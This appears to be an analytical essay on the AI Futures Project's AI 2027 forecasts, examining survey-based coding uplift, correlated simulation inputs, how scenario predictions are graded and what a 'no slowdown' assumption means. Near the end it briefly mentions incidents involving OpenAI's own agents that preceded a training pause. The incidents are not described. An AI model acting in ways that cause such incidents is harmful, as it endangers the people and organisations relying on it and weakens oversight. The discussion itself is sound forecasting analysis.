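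The surveys also provide much of the evidence for the doubling time. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The 1.25 was the median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean, so part of the increase may come from comparing different groups and different averages. Kokotajlo arrives at five months by correcting for the later model's unusually high ability and giving weight to colleagues who expect slower growth.

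An accurate figure for how much AI speeds up coding wouldn't show how much it speeds up research. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it four times as fast. The project then takes 70% as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of only 1.4. If AI makes coding 20 times as fast, the factor rises only to 1.6. Sarma and colleagues add that automating more research doesn't guarantee faster progress, since companies may need the extra work just to keep up the current pace.

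### Inputs that depend on one another

The group runs its simulation many times with different inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, to see how uncertain the result is. The range of results can be misleading if the program varies the inputs independently when they are related in reality.

The two uplift inputs, for example, could be wrong for the same reason. If employees increasingly exaggerate how much AI helps them, the current uplift is lower than the surveys suggest and the doubling time is longer. Suppose the current uplift is equally likely to be 2 or 1.5, and the doubling time is equally likely to be four months or six.

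| Current uplift | Doubling time | Months until the Automated Coder | Chance if the inputs are independent | Chance if slow growth always goes with low uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 17 | 25% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 4 months | 21 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 months | 25 | 25% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 31 | 25% | 50% |

The average wait is about 24 months whether the inputs are independent or always go together, but the chance of waiting more than 30 months rises from 25% if they are independent to 50% if they always go together. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence could therefore be far too confident about the result, even with the right range for each input.

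The same applies to research taste. In August, a single forthcoming evaluation led Lifland to raise two inputs, how quickly AI's research taste improves (from 2.1 to 2.3) and how much better the best researchers are than typical ones (from 3.7 to 4). If that evaluation is misleading, both inputs will be wrong in the same direction. The changes were small, so this link probably matters less than the one between the uplift inputs.

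Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model gave too high a chance of an early Automated Coder, so he lowered the probability of one arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. For the later milestones, he gave less weight to runs with an early Automated Coder and more weight to the others, instead of shifting every date. This preserves whatever connection the simulation produced between an early arrival and a fast takeoff.

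Suppose a fast takeoff follows in 50% of runs with an early Automated Coder and in 20% of the rest. If early arrival has a 70% chance, the overall chance of a fast takeoff is 41%. Lowering the chance of early arrival to 60% reduces the chance of a fast takeoff to 38%, even though the 50% and 20% estimates stay the same. A forecaster who adjusted the chances of the two events separately could easily miss this.

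Halstead also set a random upper limit on the length of the takeoff, because the model leaves out AI speeding up the development of computer hardware. Each run was equally likely to have a two-year limit, a five-year limit, a ten-year limit or no limit. This quick correction ignores a likely link between software and hardware progress. AI that is unusually good at software research would probably also be good at hardware research, so short limits should be more common in runs where software improves quickly.

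### Whether three methods are three pieces of evidence

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group could estimate how capable such a system would have to be by extrapolating from task lengths, coding uplift or the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster gave the methods different weights, and the program combined the results. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo called striking because he had chosen the inputs without working out the results in advance.

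The agreement among the three methods is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three feed into the same simulation of AI progress. AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs. Sarma and colleagues warn more generally that forecasters who share social networks and incentives can make the same mistakes.

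The revenue method also shows how a forecast can use a relation in only one direction. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI ability, and the method uses this pattern to predict revenue at each level of ability. But revenue also pays for computing power, which makes later AI more capable. If investors lost confidence and companies had to rely on their own income, this effect would become much more important.

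### Grading the story

The group also compares AI 2027 with what has happened since. It estimated the pace of progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's. In August 2026, it estimated roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the group had removed some old predictions and split one measure into two.

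Kokotajlo adjusts his forecast using a pace of about 75% of the scenario's. If that pace continued, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, while a pace of 60% would delay it until early 2028. Both dates are consistent with the scenario placing the milestone about 20 months after April 2025, since 20/0.75 is about 27 months and 20/0.6 is about 33.

A single figure for a scenario's pace works well only if everything is late by the same proportion. Suppose a scenario has governments take control of AI projects after 18 months and AI take over research after 24. If political events move at 50% of the scenario's pace and technology at 90%, AI takes over research after about 27 months and governments act after 36. A government response that was meant to shape the automation of research now comes too late to do so. The average of the two paces, 70%, doesn't show that the order has reversed.

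So far, the technical predictions in AI 2027 seem to have done better than some of its predictions about how people would react. AI Futures Project considers the section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but the section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", looks inaccurate. The Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority. The forecasters also think that Anthropic and OpenAI have weaker security than OpenBrain has at this point in the story.

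Grading predictions one at a time doesn't test the links between them. Suppose two forecasters each give events A and B a 50% chance, but the first thinks they will either both happen or both fail to happen, while the second thinks they are independent. If both happen, the forecasters get the same scores for A and for B. Their scores differ only when we grade the combination, to which the first gave 50% and the second 25%. The first forecaster also gave no chance to A happening without B.

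The AI Futures Project could also grade combinations of events. For each step that happened, it could check whether the next step followed, and whether it did so for the reason given in the scenario. Each link between steps can be observed only once, so a single miss would prove little. But if technical events kept happening without the expected political response, that would suggest the project had overestimated how strongly such events lead to political responses, which is more useful to know than the average pace of events.

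### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The August update also clarifies what the dates mean. Previously, the group hadn't been clear about whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Its supplementary notes implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some forecasters had assumed they didn't. All the forecasts now assume that progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible", which AI Futures Project considers more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is.

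This is another way to drop a relation. The forecaster no longer has to estimate how incidents, laws or public opinion affect the pace of progress, because the assumption excludes any slowdown they might cause. To get back to a forecast of what will actually happen, a reader needs two more estimates:

P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival | no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival | slowdown).

Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 if nobody slows progress down. If a reader thinks a major slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would halve the 60% to 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%, or 51%. A reader who takes the 60% as the overall chance assumes, perhaps without noticing, that a slowdown is impossible or would make no difference.

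The assumption can also mean two different things. Suppose rapid technical progress has a 50% chance, and that companies or governments would respond with a pause in 60% of futures with rapid progress but only 10% of the others. If we learn that no pause has happened, the chance that we are in a future with rapid progress falls to

(0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 31%.

If no pause happens, that is evidence that there was less to be alarmed about. If we instead imagine preventing any pause, the chance of rapid progress stays at 50%. The words "as fast as is technically feasible" suggest this second meaning, which suits a question about technology. A survey that asked people to forecast "given no pause" could get a mix of answers based on both meanings.

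The assumption leaves out events like those of 2026, when OpenAI paused training and shelved a planned release after incidents involving its own agents. The incidents may have caused these decisions, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it. More capable agents could cause incidents and, separately, lead a company to adopt stricter rules. To estimate the effect of the incidents, we would need to know what OpenAI would have done without them.

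Progress can itself cause a slowdown, which matters more for a forecast of dates. The simulation includes the loop in which progress speeds up research but excludes the opposing one, in which progress leads to incidents and pauses. In the example of quarterly progress, if the company with immediate feedback stopped all work for one quarter, it would be at 28.4 units after three years instead of 43.5. It would reach 43.5 three months later, so one short pause has little effect on a date several years away. Repeated pauses could matter much more, especially if each jump in ability caused another pause.

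The assumption also makes the forecast harder to grade. If the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by 2030 and there have been several long pauses, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition wasn't met, but nobody could then tell whether the technical forecast was right. They could partly solve this by stating in advance how long a pause would have to last, and at how many companies, before the forecast no longer counts.

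### What such scenarios offer a government

Sarma and colleagues describe AI 2027 as the most detailed public statement of the view that scaling current methods will soon lead to human-level AI. (Language models drafted most of their review, and the researchers directed and checked the work.) They argue for using forecasts as scenarios because a plausible story with serious consequences can be worth planning for even if its dates are probably wrong. Governments already prepare for wars and terrorist attacks without agreeing on how likely they are.

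Sarma and colleagues' objections apply to the models more than to the story. Small teams build these models, outsiders rarely test them, and modest changes to uncertain inputs can move the results by many years. Nobody can check forecasters' accuracy on human-level AI before it arrives. Sarma and colleagues also observe that AI passed professional exams and reached other remarkable milestones, but no single one caused a dramatic change in policy. This is a useful warning to anyone writing a scenario in which governments react promptly to each new capability.

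They also argue that a forecast can affect what it predicts. A prediction of rapid progress may speed progress up by attracting investment and talent, or slow it down by alarming regulators. A story as widely read as AI 2027 could do either, so its publication is itself an event that could affect the events it forecasts. Neither the story nor the simulation seems to include these effects, and it is hard to say whether they would make the forecast more or less accurate overall.

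For policymakers, Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different decisions. The forecasters can answer some of these questions with the August model. Because it now simulates the leading AI model's training explicitly, they can reduce the available computing power and see how much later each milestone arrives. This estimates the effect of a limit on computing power, but not how likely governments are to adopt one.
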